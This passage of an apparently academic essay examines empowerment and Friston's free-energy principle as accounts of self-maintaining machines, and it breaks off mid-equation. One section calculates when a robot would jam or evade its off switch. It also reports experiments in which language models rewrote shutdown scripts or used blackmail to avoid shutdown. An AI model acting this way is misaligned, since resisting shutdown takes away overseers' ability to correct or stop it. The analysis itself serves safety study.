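Guckelsberger and Salge ask whether empowerment can satisfy the two principles, not whether the principles are enough for a machine to have a perspective of its own. They argue that a precarious agent has to obtain matter and energy, and that to do so it must be able to change the world in ways it can perceive. Empowerment measures that capacity. If empowerment falls to zero, the agent can no longer supply itself, its internal processes break down one after another, and it cannot recover without help. From this they infer that zero empowerment marks the agent's viability boundary and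 that empowerment can serve as a proxy for its internal organisation.

Guckelsberger and Salge then point out that maintaining empowerment preserves the capacity to maintain it. An agent with an intact organisation can act and perceive, so its empowerment is above zero, and this lets it get what its organisation needs. They compare this with Maturana and Varela's description of an autopoietic system as one that holds its own organisation constant, and conclude that any system that keeps its empowerment above zero has operational closure.

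To meet the demand for regulation, the agent has to maximise its empowerment, not just keep it above zero. Empowerment comes in degrees and concerns the future, so an agent can register that its situation is getting worse while it still has control. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a strong wind. A gust is more likely to blow the agent off and leave it unable to act when it is near the edge, so an empowerment maximiser can treat the edge as riskier even if it has never survived a fall. They also cite a 2014 simulation in which empowerment maximisers stayed alive despite scarce energy.

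The argument equates zero empowerment with death. A deactivated robot can do nothing to regain control over what it senses, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that acts to keep its empowerment above zero would therefore try to prevent its deactivation.

Empowerment answers part of Froese and Ziemke's complaint about imposed goals. If the robot falls off the table and lands with its wheels in the air, it loses nearly all its influence, but it loses none by crossing the middle of the table. The designer therefore doesn't have to write a rule against falling, and a rule about the middle line would not change the robot's empowerment. Guckelsberger and Salge concede that empowerment is not truly emergent when a designer builds it in, but they consider it intrinsic enough because its value depends only on the agent's own actions and sensations.

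### Is a robot with zero empowerment dead?

Guckelsberger and Salge claim that a robot is dead if and only if its empowerment is zero. They contrast empowerment with a robot's energy level, arguing that a robot can be off with a full battery but not without its empowerment dropping to zero. This comparison supports only the inference from being off to having no empowerment. A robot with no empowerment need not be dead in the ordinary sense of the word. A robot strapped into a crate so tightly that its motors cannot move anything has no influence that it can perceive, but it is undamaged and its computer may still be running.

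However, they use "death" in a special sense, to mean the inability to regain control without outside help. They distinguish it from "information-theoretic death", a complete loss of organisation that no outside help can reverse, and they expect an agent that cannot recover by itself to end in that state eventually. By this definition, the robot in the crate is dead until someone unpacks it. The definition makes the equation easier to defend, but it also makes death much less serious, since another person can reverse it.

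Even with this definition, the equation fails if someone will switch the robot back on later. Suppose a technician switches the robot off every evening and on again every morning. The robot cannot restart itself, so by the definition it dies every night. Yet if its horizon extends far enough into the next day, its empowerment is above zero even in the middle of the night, because what it can do after the restart counts, as with the short stops in the corridor. The formula includes everything that will happen within the horizon, including the technician's actions, and does not distinguish recovery with help from recovery without it.

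If a timer inside the robot replaces the technician and the horizon is one hour, the robot's empowerment is zero for most of the night. But it will recover without anyone's help, so it is not dead by Guckelsberger and Salge's definition. Zero empowerment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being dead in their sense.

They grant that turning off a present-day robot is usually not much of a problem, because most robots do not have to keep repairing themselves, but they reply that a robot nobody turns back on will eventually fall apart. This is true, but a parked car will eventually fall apart too. The decay would matter for self-maintenance if the robot could have prevented it by running, and a machine that repairs nothing cannot do so. Running may even speed up the decay, because gears and bearings wear with use. Such a robot could last longer switched off in a cupboard, with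 zero empowerment, than at work with high empowerment. Froese and Ziemke's view of the switch therefore fits existing robots better.

### Influence without self-production

The step from empowerment above zero to operational closure is harder to defend. A box on a wall might have a motorised shutter, a light sensor and mains power. It can open or close the shutter and sense the difference, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, which it may keep for decades. It neither makes nor repairs any of its parts, and the motor would stay intact if the sensor failed.

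An agent can maintain its empowerment without producing anything, so it is not enough to answer that the box has empowerment but does nothing to maintain it. The two-step maximiser on the dry floor of the corridor has no parts to rebuild, and it keeps 2.32 bits of empowerment for ever by going to the middle square and staying there.

Operational closure requires a network of different processes that enable one another. Guckelsberger and Salge describe a real circularity, since an agent needs some influence now to secure influence later, just as a gambler needs chips to win more chips. But a single quantity that depends on its own earlier value is not a network of different processes.

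Guckelsberger and Salge's argument does support the claim that if an agent already consists of precarious processes that need outside supplies, losing all influence over its surroundings will usually destroy it, and a drive for empowerment may help to keep it going. Some of their own statements come close to this. They say that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious; a designer has to specify the precariousness, or it has to arise from the agent's dependence on its surroundings.

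Guckelsberger and Salge also admit that they have not shown self-distinction, the other half of Maturana and Varela's definition, and that they assume the agent already has a boundary. The formula requires this assumption because one has to decide which variables are the agent's sensors and which are its actuators before calculating empowerment. The calculation works for any choice, so one can calculate the empowerment of a robot, of its left arm, or of the robot together with the trolley it is pushing. An autopoietic system would have to establish its boundary through its own activity. In their conclusion, they nevertheless call empowerment-driven agents autopoietic, without repeating these reservations.

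They suggest a more modest use for empowerment in the strict kind of enactive engineering, where the designer shapes only the surroundings. The designer could use empowerment as a guide to creating surroundings that give rise to regulating processes with an effect similar to empowerment maximisation. They propose this as research and report no attempt to carry it out.

The argument that empowerment provides adaptivity also has a gap. On the windy bridge, the middle is the safest place and has the most room to move, so an agent that seeks options also finds safety. In the corridor, however, the square next to death had higher two-step empowerment than the corner, even on the slippery floor. An agent that follows empowerment can therefore move closer to its viability boundary because it has more options there, which is the opposite of what Di Paolo's adaptivity requires.

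### Can a system regulate its own organisation?

Guckelsberger and Salge rely on a remark by Maturana and Varela that not all enactivists accept. The idea behind it is attractive because ordinary homeostasis protects a few variables but not the mechanism that regulates them. Froese and Ziemke, who cite the same remark, say that some writers describe autopoiesis as second-order homeostasis. A system that holds its whole organisation constant also protects the regulating mechanism, which is part of that organisation. Guckelsberger and Salge regard maintaining empowerment as a case of this.

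Maturana and Varela called an autopoietic machine homeostatic, "or rather a relations-static", but Guckelsberger and Salge's quotation replaces this correction with an ellipsis, which makes the original wording seem less cautious. The correction matters because critics deny that organisation is something a system could regulate. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees because 19 degrees is slightly too cold, and the size of the difference can guide the heating. Organisation in Maturana and Varela's sense is either present or absent, so there is no error to correct until the organisation is lost, and by then the system no longer exists. Froese and Ziemke themselves state that autopoiesis does not come in degrees.

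Guckelsberger and Salge could reply that the agent can regulate its organisation indirectly by regulating its empowerment, which comes in degrees and which they already describe as a proxy. A ship is either afloat or sunk, but the crew can keep it afloat by watching the water level in the hull. Di Paolo's adaptivity works in a similar way, because a living system can be nearer to or farther from its viability boundary.

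This reply would save the idea of regulation but weaken the claim about autopoiesis. A crew that controls the water level is practising ordinary homeostasis, which doesn't make the ship produce itself. The reply also depends on how well the proxy tracks what it stands for. Watching the water level works because taking on water sinks ships. But someone who has eaten a death cap mushroom may feel well for hours while the poison damages their body, and during that time their empowerment over the next few minutes is as high as ever.

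We could also read Maturana and Varela as describing a result. The oak keeps its organisation from seedling to old age, but nothing inside it has to measure or correct that organisation. The critics could accept this reading, and it fits the word "relations-static". But it does not support the claim that an agent becomes autopoietic by regulating a variable.

### Would the robot defend its switch?

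The prediction about shutdown withstands these objections because it does not require operational closure. A machine that produces none of its parts may still resist being switched off if its objective favours doing so. For this to happen, the robot must foresee the shutdown and be able to prevent it, and the shutdown must last long enough, relative to the horizon, to reduce its empowerment. Its behaviour then depends on whether it aims to maintain or maximise its empowerment. These aims can lead to different decisions, although Guckelsberger and Salge treat maintaining as a special case of maximising.

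Take a robot with two arms that can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes within its horizon, which gives it 3 bits. A person is about to press its off switch with probability $p$, and if that happens the robot will stay off for longer than its horizon. The robot expects no later attempt. It can jam the switch by wedging one arm into it permanently, which leaves it with four outcomes, or 2 bits. If it leaves the switch alone, its average empowerment afterwards is $3(1-p)$, so a maximiser jams the switch only if

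$$3(1-p) < 2,$$

which means that $p$ is greater than one third. A robot whose only aim was to keep its empowerment above zero would jam the switch however small $p$ was. It would sacrifice an arm to remove a risk of one in a thousand, while the maximiser would accept a risk of one in four to keep both arms free. The maximiser on the slippery floor made a similar trade.

The prospect of a restart reduces the maximiser's incentive to jam the switch. If the person will switch the robot back on early enough for it to have 2 bits of empowerment even while off, it has no incentive to jam the switch at any value of $p$.

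An active inference robot's decision depends on its prior preferences. Suppose these preferences assign a probability of 0.7 to running and 0.3 to being off, the person presses the switch with probability 0.3, and ambiguity plays no role. Leaving the switch alone then matches the preferences exactly and has a risk of zero, while jamming it makes running certain and has a risk of 0.51 bits, so the robot favours leaving it alone. If the preferences are 0.99 for running and 0.01 for being off, leaving the switch alone has a risk of 1.12 bits and jamming it only 0.01, so the robot favours jamming. A designer can thus make the robot accept shutdown at a certain rate, but if people press the switch much more often than the preferences specify, the robot again has a reason to interfere.

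Language models have also resisted shutdown in experiments, although they were not trained to maximise empowerment or minimise expected free energy. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In 2025, Palisade Research, an independent research organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a shutdown script would run if they asked for the next one. Some models disabled or rewrote the script. In a simulated office built by the AI company Anthropic, some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its newer models did this rarely or never in the same test, though it had found other kinds of misconduct. Chin emphasises that the researchers designed these situations to provoke such behaviour, and explains it as instrumental, like the delivery robot's recharging, because a system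 cannot finish its task once it is off. Palisade's researchers suggested that training may also play a part, because it rewards models for getting around obstacles, and a shutdown script is an obstacle. Both explanations start from a task, whereas an empowerment maximiser could resist being switched off even if it had no task. The models resisted more when the researchers told them that they would never run again. An empowerment maximiser would also resist a permanent stop more than a brief one, but this similarity does not show that the models calculate anything like empowerment.

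### Empowerment in place of Asimov's laws

For people who work near robots, a machine that defends its switch is a hazard. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, nevertheless include self-preservation among the motives they want a robot to have, and they combine it with motives that concern people. They took the combination from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. His robots must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless this would cause harm, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with either of the other duties. Real robots cannot reliably interpret a word such as "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani therefore replaced each law with a channel capacity that a robot could estimate:

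| Quantity | Channel | Corresponding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to the robot's sensors | Protect itself |
| Human empowerment | From the human's actions to the human's sensors | Protect people |
| Transfer empowerment | From the human's actions to the robot's sensors | Obey |

The robot chooses its actions to raise all three. Salge and Polani present this as a way to capture part of what makes the laws appealing, and do not claim it is a complete ethics for robots.

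In one simulation, a safety device shuts the robot down whenever it comes within a fixed distance of a person. The robot's empowerment is zero inside that distance and reduced just outside it, because the person may step closer. A robot that maximized only its own empowerment would tend to keep away from people. It could stay nearer if it could predict well where the person was heading.

Salge and Polani also describe a computer game in which a companion character was meant to accompany the player through a dungeon. When the player had a bow, the companion always stayed out of the line of fire, because it assumed that the player was as likely to shoot as to do anything else. The problem eased when the researchers had the companion assume that the player would never destroy the companion's empowerment.

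Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to help. In another simulation, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot's body blocks the beam, so a robot that maximises human empowerment would step into the beam without being told to. It would do this only when the person was near enough to use the gap, and it would avoid standing right beside the person, where it would be in the way.

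A robot that seeks transfer empowerment has a reason to stay where a person can stop it. In the simulation with the safety device, transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot or leave it running by stepping forward or back. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall at the same distance. Salge and Polani explain that control over something two agents share is limited, so if one agent has full control of it, the other has none.

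These additional motives can change the two-armed robot's decision. Suppose the switch also turns the robot back on, the person can see whether the robot is running, and the person has no other influence on it. A working switch then adds 1 bit each to human empowerment and transfer empowerment, whether the robot is currently on or off. Jamming the switch removes both bits. If all three quantities have equal weight, leaving the switch alone is worth $3(1-p)+2$ and jamming it is worth 2, so the robot leaves the switch alone whenever $p$ is less than 1. If human empowerment and transfer empowerment each have half the weight of robot empowerment, the robot jams the switch when $p$ exceeds two thirds.

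But neither human empowerment nor transfer empowerment rewards obedience as such. Salge and Polani note that the calculation does not depend on how well the robot's action matches the human's, provided that the robot responds consistently. Suppose the robot reliably steps aside whenever the person reaches for the switch. The person's movement still determines where the robot ends up, and both of them can perceive the result, so human and transfer empowerment keep their extra bits. If the robot keeps all its options when it steps aside, the total with equal weights is 5 bits, compared with $5-3p$ for a robot that lets the person press the switch. Evasion therefore scores higher if there is any chance of a press. A designer who wants the robot to stop on request has to add that requirement separately, or use a shutdown mechanism that the robot cannot evade.

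How to set the weights is an open question. Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking like Asimov's because a robot can nearly always improve human empowerment a little, so under such a ranking it would never act on its other motives. Their example of the alternative is the dungeon game, where the companion acted on a weighted sum. When enemies threatened both characters, the companion first escaped death while the player took minor damage, and then rescued the player. This violated the order of Asimov's laws, but the player lost little and kept a useful companion.

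Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment alone might produce the right balance if the robot evaluated it over a long enough horizon. The robot would then find that it has to keep working to protect people later, and that responding to them reliably extends what they can do. They acknowledge that current methods can't handle horizons this long and that their approach best suits interactions with immediate consequences.

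If the conjecture is right, the robot would preserve itself only as a means of supporting people's options, and it would accept shutdown when its operation no longer did so. However, the robot would judge this itself, using its own forecast of people's future. If it expected someone to have fewer options without it, it could resist that person's attempt to switch it off, and do so for the person's own sake.

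## A simulated soup of particles: the free-energy argument that whatever persists maintains itself

Unlike Guckelsberger and Salge, who assumed that their robot already had a boundary and an objective, Friston (2013) assumed neither in *Life as we know it*. He simulated a soup of particles that only push, pull and excite one another. He argued that something that appears to maintain itself will almost inevitably form in any such soup if the particles interact only over short distances. He supported this claim with a mathematical derivation, which has drawn most of the later criticism.

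### The particles and their blanket

The soup contains 128 particles, each representing something like a large molecule. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three electrochemical variables, which fluctuate chaotically and respond to the average of the same variables in all particles less than one unit away. Particles repel each other strongly when they are very close, and a weaker force attracts them if their electrochemical states agree. Friction slows the particles, and another force draws them towards the centre. Friston also prevented a randomly chosen third of the particles from affecting the electrochemistry of others.

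Some settings of the forces produce violent collisions that never die down, and others produce something close to a crystal. With most settings, the particles settle into a cluster after about 1,000 simulated seconds but keep moving within it.

To find a blanket, Friston ran the soup for 2,048 seconds and recorded which particles had affected which others during the last 256. He entered the results in a matrix $A$ and computed

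$$B = A + A^{\mathsf T} + A^{\mathsf T}A,$$

which links each particle to those it affects, to those that affect it, and to those that affect the same particles as it does. He took the eight particles most strongly tied into this network as the internal ones. The particles linked to them through $B$ formed the blanket. He called a blanket particle sensory if outside particles affected it and active if they did not. This left 82 external particles, so there must have been 38 in the blanket.

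The internal particles lay close together with the blanket around them. Active particles supported the sensory ones from beneath, which reminded Friston of the skeleton of protein fibres under a cell's surface. The particles that could not affect others had all moved to the edge of the soup.

Friston then tested whether the electrochemical activity of the internal particles could predict movements outside the blanket. As a control, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than any particle in the control. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more such results. For five or more it is about 0.0034, and both figures treat the external particles as independent, although they interact. The evidence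 for a statistical link is therefore weaker than Friston reports, though still fairly good. As he points out, such a link does not show whether the internal particles respond to external events or help cause them.

In a final test, Friston "lesioned" the internal, sensory or active particles by stopping them from affecting the electrochemistry of their neighbours. The intact cluster kept its arrangement for another 512 seconds, but each lesioned cluster fell apart. He took this as evidence of autopoiesis.

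The lesions show that the cluster keeps its shape only while its particles keep exciting one another, which is somewhat like precariousness. But the soup does not satisfy Maturana and Varela's definition, which requires processes that make the system's components. The same 128 particles exist at the start and at the end, and a particle that drifts out of a ruined cluster is undamaged.

### The derivation in steps

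Friston's derivation applies to any system of this general kind, alive or not. It starts from the equation $\dot z = f(z) + \omega$, introduced earlier, which describes the system and its surroundings together. Friston assumes that they are ergodic, meaning that averages over a long enough time settle down, and so assumes that a steady state exists. The share of time spent in a state can then serve as its probability $p(z)$.

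The next step rewrites the regular part of the motion in terms of surprisal. If we write $u(z) = -\ln p(z)$ for the surprisal of a state, then

$$f(z) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla u(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla u$ points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest, and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the noise. The part with $\Gamma$ moves the system downhill towards more probable states, counteracting the noise that keeps scattering it. The part with $Q$, which physicists call solenoidal flow, carries the system around at constant surprisal, like a walker circling a hill without going up or down.

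This step follows from the first by mathematics alone, under some technical conditions. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) notes that the noise must be Gaussian and have no memory, and that $Q$ and $\Gamma$ are constant only in special cases.

An example with one variable shows how little the rewriting adds. Suppose a body's temperature $T$ returns towards 37 degrees at a rate of $0.5\,(T-37)$ degrees per hour, with noise of strength $\Gamma = 0.02$. Its steady state is a bell curve around 37 with variance $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$. The slope of the surprisal is then $(T-37)/0.04$, and multiplying it by $-0.02$ gives back the original pull of $-0.5\,(T-37)$. The body "descends its surprisal" because we calculated the surprisal from how its temperature changes, and the same calculation works for a corpse in a room at 20 degrees, with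 20 in place of 37.

The derivation then assumes that the sensory states $s$ and active states $a$ form a Markov blanket between the external states $x$ and the internal states $m$. Friston argues that this assumption nearly always holds when forces are short-range, because distant parts can influence each other only through what lies between them.

Since the internal and active states do not respond directly to the external ones, one can average over the external states and describe the motion using only the surprisal of the system's own states:

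$$f_m(s,a,m) = (Q_{mm} - \Gamma_{mm})\,\nabla_m\, u(s,a,m),$$

with a similar equation for $a$. Friston finds this remarkable, because the internal states behave as if they knew where they were in relation to external states hidden from them. The short form of the equation also leaves out any circulation that links internal states to the blanket. This is a further assumption, which Friston did not state in 2013.

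In the step to inference, each internal state encodes a belief $q(x\mid m)$ about the outside, with the free energy

$$F(s,a,m) = u(s,a,m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x\mid m)\,\|\,p(x\mid s,a,m)\big].$$

If the second term is always zero, the internal and active states descend both free energy and surprisal. Treating an internal state as a belief is an interpretation, but the claim that a suitable $q$ exists is mathematical and can be false.

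Finally, Friston considers the active states. In a steady state, average surprisal over the long run equals the entropy of the system's states, a measure of how dispersed they are. Because free energy is never less than surprisal, action that keeps free energy low appears to preserve the system by keeping it from dispersing.

### Is persistence a premise or a conclusion?

Friston knew that earlier versions of the argument were somewhat circular. They held that biological systems must minimise free energy to exist. He reversed this, arguing that anything that exists will appear to minimise free energy.

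The reversed argument still begins with persistence. Once we assume a steady state, its entropy is fixed, and so is the average surprisal. In the body-temperature example above, the pull and the noise already determine how far the temperature spreads. The last step describes action as limiting this spread, but the first step has already assumed a limit. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) acknowledge in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that they stipulate the steady state, and they also define a "thing" by stipulation as something with a Markov blanket.

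Friston acknowledges that real systems cannot last indefinitely and satisfy the assumption of ergodicity only over a certain period. A mayfly might roughly satisfy it for an afternoon, but over a year its matter is far more likely to be scattered than arranged as a mayfly. To apply the argument, a modeller therefore has to choose a period during which the mayfly persists. Enactivists also object that a being with a history may never be in a steady state.

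For the soup, by contrast, Friston ran a simulation and found which settings let a cluster persist. The finding depends on the forces he chose, including the one that pulls every particle towards the centre. He says his account does not address which conditions allow persisting systems with blankets to arise.

The derivation is more informative about how the inside of a system relates to its surroundings. If it is right, the internal states of anything that persists behind a Markov blanket carry organised information about what lies outside it, a conclusion that was not assumed at the outset. This is the part that the mathematical critics dispute.

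### Self-evidencing

Hohwy developed the idea of self-evidencing in *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016). He took the term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who called an explanation self-evidencing if the event it explains is also the main evidence for it. For example, a burglary explains a broken window, and the broken window may be the only reason to think there was a burglary. In Hohwy's account, the brain's model of the world explains its sensory input, and the better it explains that input, the more evidence the input provides for the model.

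Friston and colleagues extend this to anything in a steady state. They treat its steady-state probabilities as its model, and argue that whatever exists acts to increase the evidence for its own existence. For example, when a body with a normal temperature of 37 degrees warms to 38, its surprisal is 12.5 nats above the minimum. If sweating brings the temperature back to 37, the log evidence for the body's model rises by 12.5 nats.

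A careful investigator gives up a hypothesis when enough evidence counts against it, whereas a self-evidencing system changes the facts to fit its model. Calling a system self-evidencing does not explain the mechanism, since sweating cools the body by evaporation whether or not anyone calculates the evidence. The description also applies to things that are not alive. The corpse at 20 degrees stays close to its most probable temperature too, which is evidence that it is a corpse in a cool room. Self-evidencing therefore means that a system continues to be what it currently is, and an organism staying alive is only one case of this.

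### Behaving as if, and having a drive

A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back down as if it sought the bottom. Gravity and the shape of the bowl explain this completely, so there is no need to credit the marble with a desire. The free-energy principle supports a similar description of systems that persist.

Friston mostly writes that such systems "appear to" minimise free energy and maintain themselves. Near the end of the 2013 paper he calls the resulting homeostasis "as illusory as the free energy minimization upon which it rests." In 2021, Friston and colleagues wrote that the principle is not a claim that a system settling into a steady state minimises free energy, only that one can always read the process as an approximation to a kind of inference.

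*A Hybrid Human-Neurorobotics Approach to Primary Intersubjectivity via Active Inference* uses stronger language, attributing to living things a "fundamental drive for existence" and presenting Markov blankets, active inference and autopoiesis as following from it. This reverses the derivation, which starts from persistence and a Markov blanket and concludes that the system will appear to have such a drive. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* argues that one can accept the free-energy principle without treating perception as unconscious inference, and can explain how the principle applies to an organism through the organism's dynamic coupling with its environment.

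Critics object that the "as if" reading predicts little. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, compare it with the statement that a population of organisms maximises, on average, the number of genes it passes on. Even where this is true, it reveals little about what a particular animal will do, because that depends on the animal's history. An animal that worked out at every moment how to maximise its fitness would probably behave differently from real animals.

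The lesions in the soup removed the influences that hold the cluster together, so they do not test whether it has a drive to persist. A wall collapses when its mortar is scraped out, but that does not show that the wall had been trying to stand. A test for such a drive would need to threaten the cluster while leaving it able to respond.

Suppose people switch a robot on and off at random so that it is off half the time, and it never resists. In its steady state, being on and being off each have a probability of one half and a surprisal of 1 bit. The free-energy principle describes this robot as well as it describes one that keeps people away from its switch and is never off, so the principle gives no reason to expect that a robot will resist being switched off.

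Such an expectation has to come from the robot's design, as it did for the active inference robot with strong preferences for running. Friston and colleagues find the principle more interesting in practice when engineers use it in reverse, specifying a desired steady state and then building a system that moves towards it. Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms do not affect agents designed to minimise free energy.

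### Connections and correlations

Biehl and colleagues examined the 2013 derivation and found that the literature had treated two definitions of a Markov blanket as equivalent. The first requires that internal and external states have no direct effect on each other in the equations of motion. The second requires that, at steady state, internal and external states be statistically independent given the present blanket states. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy each definition without the other.

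Three ponds on a hillside show how the two definitions differ. The top pond drains into the middle one, the middle one drains into the bottom one, and rain falls on each at random. The top and bottom ponds have no direct connection, so the middle pond is a blanket by the first definition. But if we know the middle pond's present level, and the bottom pond is fuller than we would expect from it, the middle pond was probably higher a little while ago and has been falling. That suggests the top pond is low, so the bottom pond still carries information about the top one. If all three ponds drain at the same rate and receive equally variable rain, a small correlation of about −0.04 remains, whereas the second definition requires exactly zero.

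Friston used the first definition to identify the blanket in the soup, working from the record of which particles affected which. Friston and colleagues later wrote that this rule, which collects the influences on a variable, its effects and the other influences on those effects, cannot be applied directly to the couplings in a dynamical system. The blanket of 38 particles may still make the inside and outside nearly independent, but the procedure does not establish this.

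Biehl and colleagues also examined the circulation that the 2013 paper left out. In general it does not vanish, even if both definitions hold. A later version of the theory removes most of it by assumption. Combined with the first definition, this assumption means that sensory states can no longer directly influence internal states, nor active states external ones. The four groups form a chain running from external to sensory to active to internal states. Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

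Their most damaging result concerns the belief $q(x\mid m)$. They found systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but for which no such belief makes the free-energy equations true. They also showed that where a suitable $q$ exists, it can be arbitrarily far from the belief of an ideal reasoner. The derivation requires only that the divergence between the two beliefs have zero slope. A constant divergence of 1,000 nats meets that requirement, but a system with that divergence would not have solved any inference problem.

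Friston and colleagues reply that some of these observations are correct but that none refutes the principle. They restrict it to systems that satisfy both definitions and have no circulation between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They regard the chain as a special case that may be common, for example in a simple cell. They accept that the gap between the two beliefs can be large, but argue that its size does not affect the motion as long as it stays roughly constant, though they concede that nothing guarantees it will.

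In this later version, the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given state of the blanket, and the internal state at any particular moment may differ from it. Friston and colleagues compare this to how neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus. Biehl and colleagues consider this version a different proposal, to which their counterexamples do not apply. They add that its beliefs depend entirely on the sensory and active states, so it is unclear in what sense the internal states encode them.

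The reply saves the principle by giving up two claims of the 2013 paper: that a blanket follows almost automatically from short-range forces, and that the system's actual internal states have to encode the right belief. Friston and colleagues give a mercury thermometer as an example of what remains. The surrounding temperature is external, the bulb's temperature is sensory, the mercury's volume is active and the column's height is internal. One can say that the thermometer infers the room's temperature, but it does nothing to keep itself from breaking.

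### Weakly coupled systems and averages

Aguilera and colleagues asked how often the assumptions hold. They studied the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, in which effects are proportional to their causes and variables influence each other weakly. They argue that if the derivation fails in these systems, it is unlikely to succeed in more complicated ones such as organisms.

In these systems, the internal and external states are independent given the blanket only if a certain quantity $H_{xm}$ is zero. Aguilera and colleagues calculated it for noise of strength $\varsigma^2$. If we ignore the very smallest effects,

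$$H_{xm} = -\frac{1}{4\varsigma^2}\big(C_{xs}C_{ms}^{\mathsf T} + C_{xa}C_{ma}^{\mathsf T}\big),$$

where $C_{xs}$ is the influence of sensory states on external states, and so on. The blanket therefore generally leaks when a single blanket state drives both the inside and the outside. In the ponds, the middle one drives only the bottom one, so this expression is zero and only a much smaller leak remains. Aguilera and colleagues found a few exceptions, such as weakly coupled loops in which influence runs in one direction only, but in general an exact blanket requires the strengths of the influences to cancel by coincidence.

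Removing the circulation is even more restrictive, because it requires any two of the four groups of states to influence each other equally. An eye and the sun don't meet this condition, since the eye responds to the sun without affecting it. Aguilera and colleagues point out that living things rely on such asymmetries to regulate their exchanges of matter and energy and to keep their insides different from their surroundings.

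Aguilera and colleagues then asked what we could learn from the principle about a system that did meet these conditions. The derivation uses the average flow, the average rate of change over all the times the blanket is in a given state. The middle pond is sometimes filling and sometimes emptying when it is exactly one metre deep, so its average rate of change at that depth does not tell us which it is doing today. In the symmetric systems, they found that the average flow of the most likely external state is zero to a first approximation, although that state keeps changing. To the same approximation, the average flow and the actual change agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without ever affecting it.

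Friston and colleagues had already said that the interpretation as inference holds only on average. Aguilera and colleagues quote this reply and answer that the average usually doesn't describe what a noisy system does. Limiting the claim to averages therefore removes the inconsistency but makes the claim less informative about any individual organism.

Defenders of the principle published several comments on the article, including *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022). Another defence relaxes the definition of a blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a comment on a different critique, grants that the principle requires blankets but rejects the premise that some interesting systems lack them. It cites work on "soft" blankets, which need not separate the inside from the outside completely. An index measures how far a system is from having a perfect blanket, and as the number of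 variables grows, the probability of finding a blanket in this weaker sense approaches one. Such a definition is meant to admit cases like the ponds, whose correlation of −0.04 is close to zero. But the derivation assumes complete independence, so anyone who relies on a soft blanket has to show that a small dependence causes only a small error in the rest of the argument.

### Paths and moving blankets

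In 2023, Friston and several co-authors reformulated the principle in terms of paths, the whole histories of a system's states over time. The ponds show why this helps. If we know the complete history of the middle pond and not just its present level, we already know whether it has been rising or falling. The bottom pond depends only on that history and its own rain, so it can tell us nothing more about the top one. In symbols, with $\tau$ marking a whole history and $b$ the blanket,

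$$p(x_\tau, m_\tau \mid b_\tau) = p(x_\tau\mid b_\tau)\;p(m_\tau\mid b_\tau).$$

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, explain that this holds whenever the inside and outside do not directly influence each other and have separate sources of noise. The first definition therefore guarantees a blanket over paths. Although both write as proponents of the principle, they agree with the critics that such systems do not generally have blankets in their steady states.

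This answers the objection about blankets, but it gives up the idea that a system's present boundary separates its present inside from its present outside. Separating them requires knowing the boundary's entire history. Persistence also matters less, because the guarantee does not require a steady state. The bottom pond has a perfect blanket over paths, and would have one even if it were drying up. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else." On this view, finding a blanket is not evidence that anything maintains itself.

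Beck and Ramstead also address a problem that did not arise in the soup, where the particles were permanent. An organism keeps replacing its matter, so a molecule that belongs to its boundary today may be in the air tomorrow. In 2013, Friston denied that a candle flame could have a Markov blanket, since gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm allows the blanket to move. It labels each small element as internal, boundary or environment, and can change the label from one moment to the next. It favours divisions that make the behaviour of the whole as simple as possible to describe. They report that it correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and Newton's cradle, the desk toy with swinging metal balls.

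Moving blankets fit Jonas's description of an organism much better than fixed ones, because they allow the organism to keep its identity while its matter changes. But they fit flames and lightning bolts equally well, as Beck and Ramstead intend, so they do not distinguish things that maintain themselves from things that merely last for a while.

They go further in the same direction by defining two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever happens inside. A machine that took in and gave off everything a cell does, and responded at its surface exactly as a cell would, would therefore be the same type as the cell, even if it had been built in a factory and made none of its own parts. Maturana and Varela would call only the cell autopoietic.

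## Self-replicating chemical spots: a test for Markov blankets

The dispute over Markov blankets has mostly concerned equations and very simple systems. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, looked for a blanket in a richer system, a simulated chemical mixture in which small spots form, divide and die. Unlike the permanent particles in Friston's soup, a spot has to keep making the substance it consists of, so the spots allow a more direct test of whether a self-maintaining pattern has the blanket that the free-energy account requires.

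### How a spot keeps going

The mixture follows the Gray–Scott model, in which a substrate U and an activator V spread over a flat surface and take part in two reactions:

$$U + 2V \rightarrow 3V, \qquad V \rightarrow P.$$

When a molecule of U meets two of V, it turns into a third V, so the activator feeds on the substrate. V also decays into an inert product P. Fresh U flows in everywhere, and the same flow washes out some of both chemicals. If $u$ and $v$ are the concentrations at a point, then

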